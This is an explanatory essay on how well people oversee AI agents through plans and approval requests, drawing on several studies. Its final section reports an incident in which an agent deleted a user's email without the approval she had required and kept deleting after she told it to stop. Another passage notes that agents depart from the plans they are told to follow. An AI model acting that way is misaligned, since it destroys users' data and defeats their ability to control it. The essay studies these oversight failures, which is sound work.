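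The measure is too strict for the credit card plan, which usually worked despite its flaw, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome. It is too generous for the trip plan, which was sound, because the assistant then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and nobody could have foreseen that from the plan. The currency exchange is the clearest failure, because 89% of people trusted a plan that never worked. But people could recognise the flaw only if they remembered a rule specific to this system from the tutorial. A more ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, might have been easier to spot.

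Editing had mixed effects. It raised the success rate for the currency exchange from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that had nothing wrong with them. For the alarm, the success rate was 89% to 95% in the groups that couldn't edit and 75% to 82% in the groups that could. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. It also made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plans. People who can't tell which plans are flawed may well damage good ones by editing them.

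Checking individual actions helped with the trip to Japan because people could see which itinerary the assistant had picked. The success rate rose from 6% to 23% among those using the original plan, but most people still missed the mismatch.

GPT-3.5 made far more mistakes than current agents do, so these success rates are out of date. The finding about trust may be less dated, because it depends mainly on how people read plans. If flawed plans become rare, readers may get even less practice at finding them.

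In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents in an experiment with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. Agreeing on a plan may therefore prevent some mistakes without helping the user notice the rest.

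People also miss mistakes in finished work, which they can test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks provided, but the programmers could read it and run their own tests. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they failed to fix it and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A plan offers less to test than code does, so there is little reason to expect people to catch more mistakes in one.

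### Why a flawed plan can look sound

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request. A careful plan takes a person effort, so it is some evidence that they have thought about the job, but a language model can produce equally tidy text in seconds, whether or not the plan will work.

Readers also tend to check a plan against their own request, which they already know. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, who often checked whether the agent had understood them rather than whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. The plan didn't mention the restriction, so reading it more carefully would not have helped, whereas a driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" can look at the road.

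A description of completed steps can be persuasive in the same way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people judged answers that Magentic-UI had already produced. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

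### Time to read, and reasons not to

Many developers don't study plans closely, although they have far more time than a car passenger, who may get only a few seconds' notice. Six of the ten practitioners said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Checking the result instead of the plan is reasonable if the code is easy to undo, but it wouldn't work for a payment.

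Frequent requests for approval can also become routine. One practitioner had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks harmless, but it doesn't show what the script does.

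Felder and colleagues tried to direct readers' attention with a system called Waypoint, which sets out the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts of the plan. Sixteen developers compared it with the plan modes in Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned the plan's presentation. They felt more in control but took longer. They gave more attention to the plan's substance, but the results don't show that they caught more of its mistakes.

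### Short plans for long tasks

A car's planned path gives an exact position for every tenth of a second, but a step in a software agent's plan, such as "search for the latest papers", can cover dozens of clicks that the agent hasn't chosen yet. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action. In the 2025 experiment, about a third of the sound plans led to a wrong result, and in nearly half of those cases the assistant had chosen the right action but got a detail wrong.

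Adding the details would make the plan longer, and people already find plans tiring to read. On three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, half of Magentic-UI's plans had no more than two steps. Even so, five of their 12 participants found the plans wordy or thought single steps combined too many things.

Agents also change their plans when something unexpected happens. On a set of difficult web puzzles, Magentic-UI made a new plan in 53% of tasks. It asks for approval each time, but the user may be busy with something else, and three participants found it excessive to approve a change they had just requested. Other agents depart from their plans without asking. Felder and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues of almost 17,000 runs by programming agents, in which the agents often deviated from the plans they had been told to follow. The plan is part of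 the agent's instructions, so it can influence what the agent does, but the agent may not follow it.

One alternative is to ask the user to confirm at several points during a task. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that this cut task completion time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and that 81% of participants preferred it. Midway through a task, the user can see what the agent has done, not just what it plans to do.

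### The agent that deleted email without asking

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop. She had to run to her computer to halt it.

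The likely cause was the size of the inbox. To fit the mail into the model's working memory, the software had to condense the earlier contents, and it seems to have lost the instruction to wait. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence that the agent still had the instruction while deleting her mail.

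Yue had effectively asked for a preview, and the agent skipped it. A plan at the start would probably not have warned her, because it would have said that the agent would read the inbox, suggest deletions and wait for approval, as she had asked. She would have had every reason to accept that plan, and it might have accurately described what the agent intended at the time, but it would not have shown that the agent would later lose the instruction to wait.

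A request for approval just before the first deletion would have revealed the problem, as long as it didn't rely on the model to trigger it. In Magentic-UI, separate software makes this check, so the request would still have appeared if the developers had labelled deletion as irreversible. The request would also have had to name the messages, because the user could have mistaken a bare "Allow this action?" for the approval step she was expecting. If the agent had asked about hundreds of messages one at a time, she might soon have stopped reading the requests. A single list of everything it was about to delete would have been easier to check, and it is close to what she had originally asked for.
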